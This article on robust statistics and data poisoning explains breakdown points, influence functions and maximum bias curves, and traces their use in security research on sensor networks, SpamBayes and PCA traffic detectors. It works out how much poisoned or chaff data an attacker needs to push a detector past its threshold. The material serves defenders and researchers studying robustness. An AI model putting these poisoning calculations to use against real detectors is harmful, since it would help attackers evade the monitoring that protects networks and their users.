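Step 1 also gives a lower limit for the cap. The average of IF(X)·X cannot exceed γ* times the average of |X|, which is 0.798 for standard normal data, so γ* is at least 1/0.798, or 1.25. The median attains this minimum. Changing k gives any compromise between the median and the mean. For example, k = 1 gives a γ* of 1.46 and an efficiency of 90%, while k = 1.5 gives 1.73 and 96.5%.

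For spread, the same method clips a parabola instead of a line. Nagy shows that when the centre is known, the solution approaches the MAD as the clipping gets more severe. This limit makes the MAD the counterpart of the median for estimating spread.

With Tukey's bisquare function, ψ is zero beyond c units of spread from the centre, and c = 4.68 gives an efficiency of 95%. This works well against misplaced decimal points, but an attacker can choose a less extreme value. The bisquare's influence reaches its maximum of about 1.77 at about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, where poisoned items would look fairly ordinary. This maximum is slightly worse than the 1.64 of Huber's estimator at the same efficiency.

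### When the two measures disagree

An estimator with bounded influence can still have a breakdown point of zero. Nagy's example is an estimator that sorts the data and takes a weighted average. The weight is 6s(1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the lowest item to 1 at the highest, so items in the middle count most. This estimator is optimal for data from the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, and its influence function there is bounded.

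The highest of the ten readings carries 2.8% of the weight, so replacing the 59 with 10,000 raises the estimate from 50 to about 328, and a larger value would raise it further. The influence function does not reflect this because it holds z fixed and shrinks ε, whereas the breakdown point holds ε fixed and lets z grow. A small share ε at the top of the sorted data has a weight of about 3ε², so its direct effect is about 3ε²z. Dividing by ε gives about 3εz, which goes to zero as ε shrinks, however large the fixed z is. In a real sample, however, an attacker cannot make ε smaller than one item's share of the data.

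Conversely, an estimator can have an infinite γ* but a breakdown point above zero. Nagy's example is the rank-based normal-scores estimator. On normal data it has the same influence function as the mean, so its γ* is infinite, but its breakdown point is about 24%.

The disagreement matters most in practice for regression. Suppose a detector predicts the traffic on one link from the traffic on p other links, fitting a coefficient for each, and flags large prediction errors. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) splits an item's influence into two factors. One depends on the residual, the gap between the actual and predicted values, and the other on how extreme the predictors are. Capping ψ bounds only the residual factor, so an item with extreme predictors can still have unlimited influence.

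Generalised M-estimators fix this by also giving less weight to items with extreme predictors, for example by dividing each item's pull by the length of its predictor vector. This makes γ* finite, but the breakdown point still falls as p grows. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the clean predictors are independent and standard normal. After the weighting, each item pulls along the direction of its predictors with a strength of at most k. The attacker gives every bad item the same direction, so their pulls add up fully. The clean items point in all directions, so on average only about √(2/(πp)) of their pull opposes the attacker, which is about 25% for ten predictors and 8% for 100. The bad items therefore outweigh the clean ones once they make up about 20% of the data with ten predictors, or 7% with 100.

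This agrees with a result that *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) attributes to Maronna and colleagues, in which the breakdown point for normal predictors falls at least as fast as 1/√p. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the distribution of the clean predictors. In practice the operator usually has to estimate it from the same data, which gives the attacker a second target. According to *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, the usual generalised M-estimators have a breakdown point below one divided by the dimension, so less than 1% for 100 coefficients. In the example above, γ* grows roughly in proportion to √p but stays finite, so a defender who checked only whether the influence was bounded would miss the low breakdown point.

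Some regression methods have a breakdown point that doesn't fall in this way. The same paper on t-type estimators reaches one half by using a ψ that returns towards zero. Yohai (1987), in *High breakdown point and high efficiency robust estimates for regression*, also reached one half, with a three-stage procedure. It starts from a fit with a high breakdown point, which may be imprecise, uses the residuals to estimate the size of the errors, and then computes an M-estimate whose ψ returns to zero. But the last stage doesn't give extreme predictors less weight, so an item with extreme predictors and a moderate residual can have unlimited influence, and γ* is infinite even though the breakdown point is as high as possible.

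### What a defender can conclude from bounded influence

Statisticians call an estimator with a finite γ* "B-robust", where the B stands for bias. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that such an estimator has a bounded approximate bias when the data are close to the clean distribution. The most useful consequence for a defender is a bound on how much regression estimates change when one observation is deleted, which Víšek found to be proportional to γ* in *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*. Later researchers applied similar reasoning to trained classifiers.

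*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) uses a version of γ* that a defender can compute from the data at hand, namely the largest absolute value of the sensitivity curve. For the median of the ten readings it is 11, so an eleventh reading can move the median by at most 11/11, or 1 megabit per second. This holds even if the attacker has seen all ten readings, because the calculation keeps them fixed and covers every value that could be added.

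The guarantee doesn't cover the combined effect of many bad items. One extra reading of 10,000 raises the median of the ten readings to 51, five raise it to 54, and nine raise it to 59. With ten, the median is halfway between 59 and 10,000. Each bad reading changes the sample that the next one is added to, and γ* describes only the sample before the attack. With Huber's estimator, bad readings also raise the cap by increasing the MAD, so later ones can shift the estimate more.

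*Short course on robust statistics* says that influence-function theory no longer applies once an adversary can inspect a clean sample and then change a fixed share of it. That seems right for the large-sample results, which assume that bad items arrive at random, but too strong for the bound on the effect of a single added item.

*On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) describes the classic theory as assuming that a fraction of the data are outliers and the rest come from the true distribution. Chaff can break this assumption. If an attacker adds 5 megabits per second of it to every window, no clean data remain, and the mean, the median and Huber's estimator all rise by exactly that amount, whatever their γ*.

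## How far an estimate can be pushed before it breaks

If an attacker controls 20% of a detector's training data, the median's breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the median stays finite. The influence function is accurate only for much smaller shares of poisoned data. Ruiz-Gazen (2011), in *Robust Statistics: A Functional Approach*, notes that a breakdown point above zero does not show how an estimator behaves at contamination levels below it. Hampel called the breakdown point a "weak and simple" measure, though an important one.

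The maximum bias curve covers the range in between. For each contamination fraction ε, it gives the largest shift that bad data can cause:

B(ε) = sup |T((1 − ε)F + εG) − T(F)|

where the supremum is over every possible bad distribution G. Huber introduced this function in 1964. For the mean, B(ε) is infinite at any ε above zero. For a well-behaved estimator, the curve starts at zero with slope γ*, gets steeper, and goes to infinity at ε*. Huber compared the influence function to the effect of a small load on a bridge, and the breakdown point to the load that collapses it. In those terms, the maximum bias curve gives the sag under every load up to the collapse.

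### The median's curve

Let the clean data be standard normal, with Φ(b) the share of them below b. The attacker does the most damage by putting all the bad data on one side, say far above the centre. The new median b then satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, the equation behind the median's influence function. Solving it without assuming that ε is tiny gives, as *Short course on robust statistics* shows,

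B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

The table shows how much the assumption matters. The last column gives the straight-line forecast εγ*, with γ* = 1.25. Both shifts are in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Contamination fraction | Largest shift of the median | Forecast εγ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
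| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |

According to a rule of thumb from Hampel and colleagues, which the short course reproduces, the straight-line forecast for simple M-estimators tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, the forecast is about 13% too low at the first limit (12.5% contamination) and 27% too low at the second (25%), so "usable" seems a bit generous for security purposes.

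The median's maximum bias goes to infinity at 50% contamination, but it rises steeply only very close to that point. Even at 49.9%, an attacker can move the median by only 2.9 standard deviations.

No translation equivariant estimator can have a lower curve than this. In the short course's proof, the attacker leaves the data below b alone and adds poison above b until the upper half mirrors the lower half. The poison makes up exactly a share ε of the data, and the resulting distribution is symmetric about b. An attacker pushing the other way can produce the same shape centred at −b. The two distributions are 2b apart, so any equivariant estimator gives answers 2b apart, and at least one of them is wrong by b or more. Most of the poison lies within the range of ordinary data, so a defender could not find it by looking for outliers.

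### Equal breakdown points, different curves

Two estimators with the same breakdown point can shift by very different amounts at lower contamination fractions. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, derived the maxbias curves of several simple estimators, including the trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest quarters of the data and the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles. Both have a breakdown point of 25%. On standard normal data with 20% contamination, their formulas give a largest shift of 0.37 for the trimmed mean and 0.52 for the midpoint.

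As contamination approaches 25%, the halfway point's curve climbs to infinity, while the trimmed mean's reaches only 0.55 at exactly 25% and is infinite above that. An operator watching the trimmed mean drift during a slowly growing attack would therefore get almost no warning before it failed.

An estimator with a high breakdown point can still shift a lot under a small share of poison. Croux and Haesbroeck also studied an estimator that finds the shortest interval containing half of the data and returns its midpoint. It has a breakdown point of 50% and ignores distant values completely, but its curve is infinitely steep at zero. The worst 1% of poison shifts it by about 0.22, 17 times as much as the same share can shift the median. That poison sits only about 0.9 standard deviations from the centre, so someone who tested this estimator only with extreme values would wrongly conclude that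 it was nearly immune.

For realistic amounts of contamination, Croux and Haesbroeck favoured the trimmed mean over the other estimators they compared. Its curve stays close to the median's up to 25% contamination, and its efficiency is 84%, compared with 64% for the median.

### A detector that sounds at three spreads

An attacker can move a detector's threshold as well as its centre. Suppose a detector scores each item, clean scores are standard normal, and the detector flags any score above the centre plus three times the spread. Trained on clean data, it has a threshold of 3 and flags about one clean item in 740.

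In the first case, the detector uses the mean and standard deviation. An attacker controls 5% of the training data and gives every poisoned item a score of 20.

- The mean rises to 0.05 × 20 = 1.
- The variance is 0.95 × 1 from the clean scores' own spread, plus 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² from the gap between the two groups, for a total of 19.95. The standard deviation is therefore 4.47.
- The threshold rises to 1 + 3 × 4.47, or about 14.4.

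Now let the detector use the median and the rescaled MAD. If the attacker has a share ε of the data, the median can rise to the b of the previous formula. The MAD is the distance s from the median within which half of the data lie. If the poison is further away than s, all of that half is clean, so

(1 − ε)[Φ(b + s) − Φ(b − s)] = 1/2

This is the worst case for the whole threshold because poison outside the interval makes s as large as possible, and s also grows as the median moves away from the clean centre. At 5% contamination, b is 0.066 and s is 0.718. Dividing s by 0.6745 gives a spread of 1.06, and the threshold is about 3.3. At 30% contamination, b is 0.57, s is 1.24 and the spread is 1.84, so the threshold is about 6.1.

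| Contamination fraction | Mean and standard deviation, poison at 20 | Median and rescaled MAD, worst poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 28.1 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 33.6 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 37.5 | 9.6 |

Poison at 200 would raise the threshold based on the mean and standard deviation much further than these figures show. The robust version is clearly better at every contamination level, but 30% contamination still doubles its threshold. Most of that increase comes from the MAD, which adds 2.5 to the threshold, while the median adds 0.57. An operator who replaced the mean with the median but kept the standard deviation would therefore leave the larger source of error in place.

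At 30% contamination, poison does the most harm it can to the robust detector as long as it scores above 0.57 + 1.24, or about 1.8. Poison that scores 2 is therefore exactly as harmful as poison that scores 20. The clean detector would accept every item that scores 2, because its threshold is 3.

An attacker who wants false alarms would push the threshold down instead. In his lecture slides, Rousseeuw recommends a separate maximum bias curve for a spread that shrinks. In this example, the attacker could give 30% of the training data a score of −0.5. The median would fall to −0.5 and the rescaled MAD to about 0.61, so the threshold would drop to about 1.34. The detector would then flag 9% of normal items instead of 0.13%. A web shop would probably notice that it was blocking one customer in eleven, but its training data would not look unusual.

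### How much poison one particular attack needs

To get an attack that scores 6 past the detector, the attacker only needs to raise the threshold to 6. With the median and MAD, poisoned items have to make up about 30% of the training data to do this, although the breakdown point is 50%. If there are 10,000 clean items, the attacker has to add about 4,200 poisoned ones, rather than the 10,000 needed to reach the breakdown point.

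The influence function is even less accurate. Under its linear approximation, the threshold rises by 4.75 per unit of contamination (1.25 for the median plus 3 × 1.17 for the spread). A rise of 3 would then require 63% contamination, more than the share at which the estimates fail altogether. An engineer who relied on either measure would overestimate how much data an attacker must poison.

The useful figure is therefore the smallest ε at which a given attack passes. It depends heavily on the attack:

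| Score of the attack | Smallest contamination fraction at which it passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 41% |

If the detector uses the mean and standard deviation, 72 poisoned items scoring 20 each, or 0.7% of the training data, would let through the attack that scores 6. A single item scoring 173 would also be enough, if the detector accepted it for training.

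Ke and Avella Medina define a threshold breakdown point for a given sample. It equals m/n, where n is the sample size and m is the smallest number of items an attacker must replace to move the estimate by at least η. As η goes to infinity, it becomes the classical breakdown point. They also define the m-sensitivity, the largest shift an attacker can cause by replacing a fixed number m of items, which is a maximum bias curve for one data set.

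Replacing one of the ten traffic readings from earlier (41, 44, 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 54, 56 and 59) can move their median by at most 1.5 megabits per second. Replacing two can move it by up to 3, three by up to 5, four by up to 7.5, and five by any amount. If an attack needs a shift of 5, three bad readings are enough, even though it takes five to break the median in the classical sense.

For M-estimators whose ψ never decreases, Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula. It follows from balancing the pulls. To raise the estimate by η, the attacker does best to replace the lowest m items with enormous ones, each of which pulls upwards at the cap. The attack succeeds if those pulls at least match the downward pull of the remaining items, measured from the raised position. Take Huber's estimator with a cap of 8 and a target of 55:

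- With two readings replaced, the other eight pull down with a net strength of 24. The two bad ones pull up with 16, which is too little.
- With three replaced, the other seven pull down with 16 and the bad ones pull up with 24, so the estimate passes 55.

So Huber's estimator also tolerates two bad readings and fails at three. This calculation assumes a fixed cap. If the operator estimates the spread from the same data, an exact answer is typically intractable, and Ke and Avella Medina derive computable upper and lower bounds.

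The breakdown point also applies to statistical tests, where it is the share of corrupted data needed to reverse the decision to reject or accept a hypothesis. This is quite close to a detector's problem, because an alarm is also a yes-or-no decision.

A target-specific figure needs more information than a breakdown point. The median has a breakdown point of about one half on any continuous data, so its designer can quote the number before seeing any traffic. The 30% in the example holds only for standard normal scores, an alarm at three spreads, and an attack that scores 6. An operator has to decide in advance which attacks matter and know roughly what clean traffic looks like. If the reference data are already poisoned, the calculated tolerance will be wrong. Ke and Avella Medina's bootstrap method estimates how much the figure varies from sample to sample by randomly reweighting the data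 many times, but it does not remove bias from poison already in the data.

### When outliers hide one another

In the first version of the detector, 5% of the training data was at 20 and the threshold was 14.4, so the operator could have found all the poison by checking the training data against the detector's own rule. With 10% at 20, the threshold is 20.2, and the same check finds nothing. Statisticians call this masking, which happens when outliers distort the mean and standard deviation so much that the rule no longer flags them.

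To derive the 10% limit, suppose a share ε of the data sits at a point z so far from the clean data that its spread hardly matters.

1. The mean is εz, so the cluster lies (1 − ε)z above it.
2. The standard deviation is z√(ε(1 − ε)).
3. Dividing the first by the second, the cluster lies √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean. The distance z has cancelled out.
4. This is 3 or less when (1 − ε)/ε ≤ 9, or ε ≥ 1/(1 + 3²) = 10%.

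Moving the cluster further away doesn't make it easier to detect. A stricter rule with an alarm at two standard deviations helps somewhat, raising the limit to 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%, but it would also flag more than 2% of normal items. A nearer cluster needs less poison to escape detection, because the spread of the clean data adds noticeably to the standard deviation. For standard normal clean data, a cluster at 6 escapes the three-deviation rule once it makes up 7.5% of the dataset.

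Small samples make masking worse. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, proved that if k of n items are outliers, none can lie more than

√((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

standard deviations from the mean. They came across the problem in data on more than 600,000 disk drives in backup systems, where drives worked in groups of 14. Engineers compared how busy each drive was with the rest of its group, to find those that were wearing out. No drive ever scored above 3.474, and the team that supplied the data put this down to physical constraints. In fact it is the formula's value for n = 14 and k = 1. With two equally bad drives in a group, the highest possible score is 2.36, so a three-deviation rule would miss both. Those groups could survive two failed drives but lost data if a third failed. The engineers' rule thus stopped working exactly when the group had no more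 failures to spare.

Using the median and a robust spread mostly fixes this. Rousseeuw's slides give the logarithms of ten annual incomes, nine of them between 9.5 and 10.5 and one at 15.21. The outlier lies 2.8 standard deviations from the mean but 31 robust spreads from the median, using the interquartile range for the spread. With the median and MAD, the three-spread detector flags a cluster at 20 until it makes up about 49% of the data. A cluster at 6 goes undetected once it reaches 30%, the same fraction that lets an attack scoring 6 through. The attacker in that example could therefore poison the detector with copies of the attack.

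A high breakdown point alone is not enough reason to choose an outlier rule. *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) compared rules based on robust estimates with outward testing, which starts from the central data and tests items progressively further out. Both can have the highest possible breakdown point, but the rules based on robust estimates did better in the worst case.

Hampel reported computer experiments in which removing outliers and then taking an ordinary mean worked about as well as the best robust estimators when gross errors lay far from the other data, but considerably worse when they were closer and harder to separate. An attacker can place poisoned points close to the clean data, so the second result is the relevant one for poisoning.

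Masking also affects searches for the small set of training items whose removal would change an estimate the most, which *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines. If two outliers hide each other's effect, scoring each item separately can miss both. The paper tries a stepwise search that removes one item, recalculates, and then looks for the next. It also describes Atkinson's 1986 remedy, which fits a robust regression to subsamples to find groups of suspects and then measures the influence of each suspect.

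## How security researchers adopted the two measures, 2004 to 2011

By 2004, Hampel's two measures were more than thirty years old. *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) applied the breakdown point to a security problem simpler than anomaly detection. Many cheap sensors each send a reading to a base station, which combines them into one number, such as the average temperature of a building. An attacker who captures or fools a sensor can make it report anything.

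Wagner's example is an occupant who likes a cold building and holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor until the average temperature reading rises enough to turn on the air conditioning. With 100 sensors, raising the average by three degrees requires raising one sensor's reading by 300 degrees. Encrypting the messages wouldn't help, because the weakness is in the average itself, not in how the network computes it.

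### Wagner's resilience

Wagner treated the combining function f as an estimator of some true quantity. Its ordinary error, rms(f), is the root-mean-square gap between the estimate and the truth when nobody interferes. Its error under attack, rms*(f, k), is the largest such gap that an attacker can cause by changing k of the readings. Wagner calls f (k, α)-resilient if

rms*(f, k) ≤ α · rms(f)

α compares the damage with the estimate's usual error. An attacker who moves the estimate by less than that error gains very little.

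The table applies this definition to 1,000 sensors, ten of which the attacker has captured. The temperature readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Wagner's formulas for the median and the trimmed mean rely on an appendix that misstates how far a sorted reading moves, so the α values for those two were recalculated from the definition, for an attacker who always pushes upwards. The breakdown points are Wagner's and don't depend on those formulas.

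| Aggregate | α with ten captured sensors | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum, sum, average | Infinite | 0 |
| Average, with readings forced into 0–50 °C | Up to 8.9 | Not informative |
| Average without the top and bottom 5% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Median | 1.2 | 50% |
| Count of sensors reporting "yes" (half do) | Up to 1.6 | Not informative |

TinyDB, a database system for sensor networks, offered five aggregates: minimum, maximum, sum, average and count. One captured sensor defeats all of them except the count, because each sensor can add only 0 or 1 to it.

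Wagner defined the breakdown point as the largest share k/n for which rms*(f, k) is finite, and warned that it is informative only if the estimator is unbounded. He gave this warning a year before Davies and Gather published their clipped estimator with a breakdown point of 1. Resilience is still informative when the estimator is bounded. For the ten traffic readings on the 1,000-megabit link, the mean's α for a single bad reading can be as high as 58, which would lead an engineer to reject the mean.

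The share of bad data, ε, also had a clearer meaning for Wagner than it has for traffic detectors. Capturing each sensor takes some effort or luck, so an attacker needs a good deal of either to defeat a network that tolerates the loss of 10% of its sensors. With traffic detectors, an attacker may reach a large ε with almost no effort, because one machine can send a web server thousands of requests.

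Wagner acknowledged that these methods don't help if a fire alarm has to sound when a single sensor detects smoke, because a median would ignore that sensor. Wagner did not use the influence function, although α, like γ*, measures the damage from a small attack.

### An older limit, on labelled examples

Computer scientists already had a result about malicious training data that owed nothing to robust statistics. Nelson describes a bound that Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993. They worked in the "probably approximately correct" framework, in which a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that errs on at most a share e of new examples. An attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can in general prevent this if

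β ≥ e/(1 + e)

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a spam filter can easily label all mail except one kind, which makes up a share e of the total.

1. Clean messages of this kind make up (1 − β)e of the training data.
2. The attacker spends the whole share β on messages of the same kind with the wrong label.
3. When β = (1 − β)e, right and wrong labels are equally common. The training data look the same whichever label is right, so no learner can do better than guess.
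4. If it guesses wrong, its error is e. Solving step 3 for β gives e/(1 + e).

The argument resembles the proof that no translation equivariant estimate can withstand 50% contamination. In both, the attacker makes two different truths produce the same data. But the Kearns–Li limit depends on how accurate the learner has to be. An attacker needs 9.1% of the examples to rule out an error of 10%, but only 0.99%, or one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones, to rule out an error of 1%. A defender who wants a very accurate classifier can therefore tolerate very little poisoning, whatever the algorithm.

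The formula gives the damage an attacker can force on even the best learner, but a particular learner may do far worse. When attack messages made up about 1% of SpamBayes's training mail, the strongest version of Nelson's dictionary attack caused the filter to misclassify more than 95% of legitimate messages. The bound also applies to an attacker who can choose the labels, while Nelson's attacker could only add mail that the user would label as spam. Nelson called the bound useful but noted that not all learning systems fit the framework.

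### Sorting attacks, and a different kind of "robustness"

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out to classify attacks on learning systems in general. Their taxonomy has three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack only probes or studies a trained model.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets intrusions accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
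- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one item or a few. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any item from a broad class.

Poisoning is therefore a causative attack. The virus author who wants one particular virus accepted is making a targeted integrity attack, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an indiscriminate availability attack. The breakdown point is a much better measure of tolerance to the second kind, because a targeted integrity attack can succeed with a poisoned fraction well below the breakdown point, as the attack scoring 6 did against the detector based on the median and MAD.

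Barreno and colleagues listed "robustness" among their defences, but used the word to mean regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated or unlikely models to the quantity the learner minimises. They hoped this would leave an attacker less room to influence the model, and called their section on defences speculative.

Regularization alone doesn't raise the breakdown point of a mean. Take the web form detector, with 100 requests averaging 50 characters, and suppose the operator penalises any centre c that differs from 50. The detector then minimises

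Σ(xᵢ − c)² + λ(c − 50)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is c = (Σxᵢ + 50λ)/(n + λ), with n the number of items. With λ = 100, the poisoned request of 1,050 characters moves the centre to about 55 instead of 59.9. The attacker can undo this by sending 2,040 characters instead. The penalty halves the influence of every item but puts no cap on it, so one item is still enough. It also halves the influence of honest requests, and the detector adapts more slowly when normal traffic changes. Barreno and colleagues recognised this trade-off. Regularization does more in combination with certain loss functions, for which Christmann and Steinwart had shown in 2004 that the influence function is bounded.

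### What the Berkeley group wanted the measures for

Nelson's 2010 dissertation formally defined the breakdown point, the influence function and gross-error sensitivity, and restated them for security. It described the breakdown point as "the level of contamination required for the attacker to arbitrarily manipulate the procedure". This is slightly stronger than the statisticians' version, which requires the estimate to move without limit but doesn't require the attacker to control where it ends up. The dissertation also defines the breakdown point inconsistently, as the largest fraction of contamination an estimator tolerates in the glossary and as the smallest fraction that breaks it in the main text.

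Nelson wanted designers to use the measures to assess how vulnerable an existing system is, to compare candidate procedures and choose a replacement, and to design new procedures that are as robust as possible. The ideal procedure had a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. According to Nelson, people at the time usually chose a learning method based on the structure of their data, the method's speed, and its expected accuracy, which they often measured on a fixed dataset. Few learning systems had been built with statistical robustness in mind.

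A breakdown point doesn't require a theory of the attacker's motives, which gave robust statistics an advantage over another defence then attracting interest. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had built a classifier that anticipates how a rational attacker would disguise an item, given the cost of each change to the attacker. Nelson pointed out that these costs are hard to specify, and that an attacker could sometimes evade such a classifier by not disguising anything. Using a breakdown point still requires an assumption about how much of the data the attacker controls, and Nelson didn't regard any of the available approaches as a complete solution.

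### Figures for the estimator, not for the detector

Wagner could calculate a breakdown point for a whole system because it was a single estimator. The Berkeley group did not calculate one for either detector they studied.

For network traffic, they started from a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the standard deviation. They replaced it with PCA-Grid, a method by Croux and colleagues that uses the MAD instead. Nelson cites the MAD's breakdown point of 50% as a reason for the choice. Li and Chen had shown in 1985 that an estimator of this type has the same breakdown point as the measure of spread it uses, so the 50% also applies to the estimated directions.

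Li and Chen's robustness result doesn't automatically apply to the detector's alarm. The detector also has to estimate a centre and set a threshold on the traffic that the principal directions leave unexplained, and the operator retrains it every week. PCA-Grid only approximates the estimator that Li and Chen analysed. A failure in any of these parts could let an attack through even if poisoned data had only a bounded influence on the directions.

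The 50% breakdown point also applies to a different kind of attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker has unlimited control over a small fraction of the items, from an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any or all of the items, but only by a limited amount. They used insertion for SpamBayes and alteration for the traffic detector. Breakdown points are defined for insertion or the closely related replacement model. An attacker who adds a little chaff to every five-minute window alters 100% of the items, which exceeds every breakdown point even though the damage may be slight.

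SpamBayes presents another difficulty, because its parameters are bounded. For each word, the filter calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = N_h·n_s / (N_h·n_s + N_s·n_h)

N_s and N_h are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and n_s and n_h are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and one word has appeared in a single legitimate email and no spam. Its score is 0. If the user then labels 101 dictionary emails as spam, the score rises to 0.99. SpamBayes smooths these scores before using them, which reduces the jump somewhat. The score of a word that appeared in half of the emails of each kind rises only from 0.5 to 0.505. Since most words are rare, and a typical email contains several rare words, the attack ruins the filter. Scores always stay between 0 and 1, so the literal breakdown point is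 1.

A defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, came closest to an influence function for the whole filter. The defender trains the filter twice, with and without a candidate email, and compares the two versions on a quiz set of emails with known labels. If the candidate causes substantially more errors, the defender discards it. This comparison is the sensitivity curve with accuracy in place of an estimate, although nobody derived a worst case over all possible emails.

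RONI rejected every dictionary email in the tests that Huang and colleagues report. Screening also removed some ordinary mail. The share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell slightly, from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%. But RONI tests each email separately, so it could miss a group of emails that cause harm only in combination. It could also miss an attack on one particular future message, since such an attack might barely change accuracy on the quiz set.

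In their overview, Huang and colleagues also discuss robust statistics and recommend the MAD-based method, but they mention neither the breakdown point nor the influence function. The group had adopted the robust estimators more fully than the two measures.

### Measuring how far the boundary turns

In *Understanding the Risk Factors of Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2011), Nelson, Biggio and Laskov argued that a classifier's decisions can change completely while its parameters stay finite, so they proposed a measure based on how far contamination rotates the decision boundary.

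Poisoned data can ruin a classifier even when its parameters stay finite. Suppose a spam filter describes each email by two numbers. It subtracts the average of the legitimate emails from the average of the spam to get a vector w, and flags an email x when w·x is positive. The clean averages are (1, 0) for spam and (−1, 0) for legitimate mail, so w = (2, 0). If an attacker replaces 10% of the spam with emails at (−20, 0), the spam average moves to (−1.1, 0) and w becomes (−0.1, 0), which is smaller than before but reverses every decision.

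For a flat boundary, the rotation is the angle between the clean vector w and the poisoned vector w′:

angle = arccos( w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖) )

The lengths cancel out, as they should, because multiplying w by a million changes no decision. An angle of 0° means the boundary hasn't turned, and 180° means the two sides have swapped, as in the example. If the attacker had placed the same 10% at (1, 20), w would have become (2, 2), an angle of 45°.

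If emails are spread equally in all directions around the origin, the share that the two boundaries classify differently equals the angle divided by 180°, so a turn of 45° changes a quarter of the filter's decisions. The largest angle that an attacker can force with a share ε of the data would be the counterpart of the maximum bias curve, but it would always be finite.

The angle captures only part of what poisoning can do. If the filter flags an email when w·x exceeds a threshold, an attacker who moves the threshold can change many decisions without rotating the boundary. A detector that accepts everything inside a ball has no single direction to compare, and poisoning moves its centre. Huang and colleagues don't use the measure in their overview from the same year.

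## A backbone traffic detector tested under poisoning: PCA and ANTIDOTE

On a backbone network, a flow is the traffic that enters at one city and leaves at another, and its route is the set of links it crosses. An operator who wants to spot a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, would ideally watch every flow. But measuring flows takes a lot of resources, whereas routers can easily report the total traffic on each link, where many flows mix. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed a detector that finds spikes in single flows from link totals alone. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues showed how to poison this detector and published a robust replacement, ANTIDOTE, built on an estimator with a breakdown point of 50%.

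### Four patterns across forty links

Let x be the list of flow volumes in one time window and y the list of link totals. Then y = Ax, where the routing matrix A has a 1 wherever a flow crosses a link and a 0 elsewhere. A spike in one flow adds the same amount to every link on its route, and that amount can be too small to see on a busy link.

The detector works because traffic on different links rises and falls together. Lakhina and colleagues studied Sprint's European backbone, with 49 links, and Abilene, an American university network, with 41. In both, three or four principal components captured the vast majority of the variance, and the strongest followed the daily cycle.

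1. Subtract each link's average from its readings.
2. Use PCA to find the main directions of variation, each at right angles to the ones before it. The first four span the "normal subspace".
3. Split each new reading into the part that lies in this subspace and the rest, called the residual.
4. Raise an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold δ². The formula for δ², known as the Q-statistic, assumes normally distributed traffic.

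An attack on flow i moves the reading in the direction of column Aᵢ of the routing matrix. Only the part of that movement outside the normal subspace adds to the residual. Nelson calls its length per unit of traffic the residual rate, ν. In this notation, Lakhina and colleagues' condition guarantees an alarm for any attack of more than

2δ/ν

bytes. For a route of four links, Aᵢ has length 2, so ν is 2 times the sine of the angle between the route and the subspace. At a right angle ν is 2, at 30° it is 1, and at 10° it is about 0.35. A route at 10° could therefore carry an attack almost six times as large before the guarantee applied.

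Lakhina and colleagues had already noticed that a spike of a given size is harder to detect in the flows that vary most. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so the normal subspace aligns more closely with those flows. They treated this as a feature of naturally variable flows, but an attacker can also make a flow more variable on purpose.

### How chaff turns the subspace

The attacker picks the route of the future flood and sends chaff along it while the detector trains. A perfectly steady stream would achieve nothing, because step 1 subtracts the average. The chaff has to vary. If x is now the ordinary traffic on the route and a is the chaff,

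Var(x + a) = Var(x) + Var(a) + 2Cov(x, a)

Suppose the detector keeps only one direction. The main traffic pattern has a standard deviation of 3 units, and the target route lies at right angles to it with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds a fixed amount a to the route's traffic in a randomly chosen share p of the windows. This raises the route's variance by p(1 − p)a², to 1 + p(1 − p)a². Once that exceeds 9, the variance of the main pattern, PCA keeps the route's direction instead.

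| Share of windows with chaff | Chaff needed per affected window | Average chaff over all windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.4 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2.8 |

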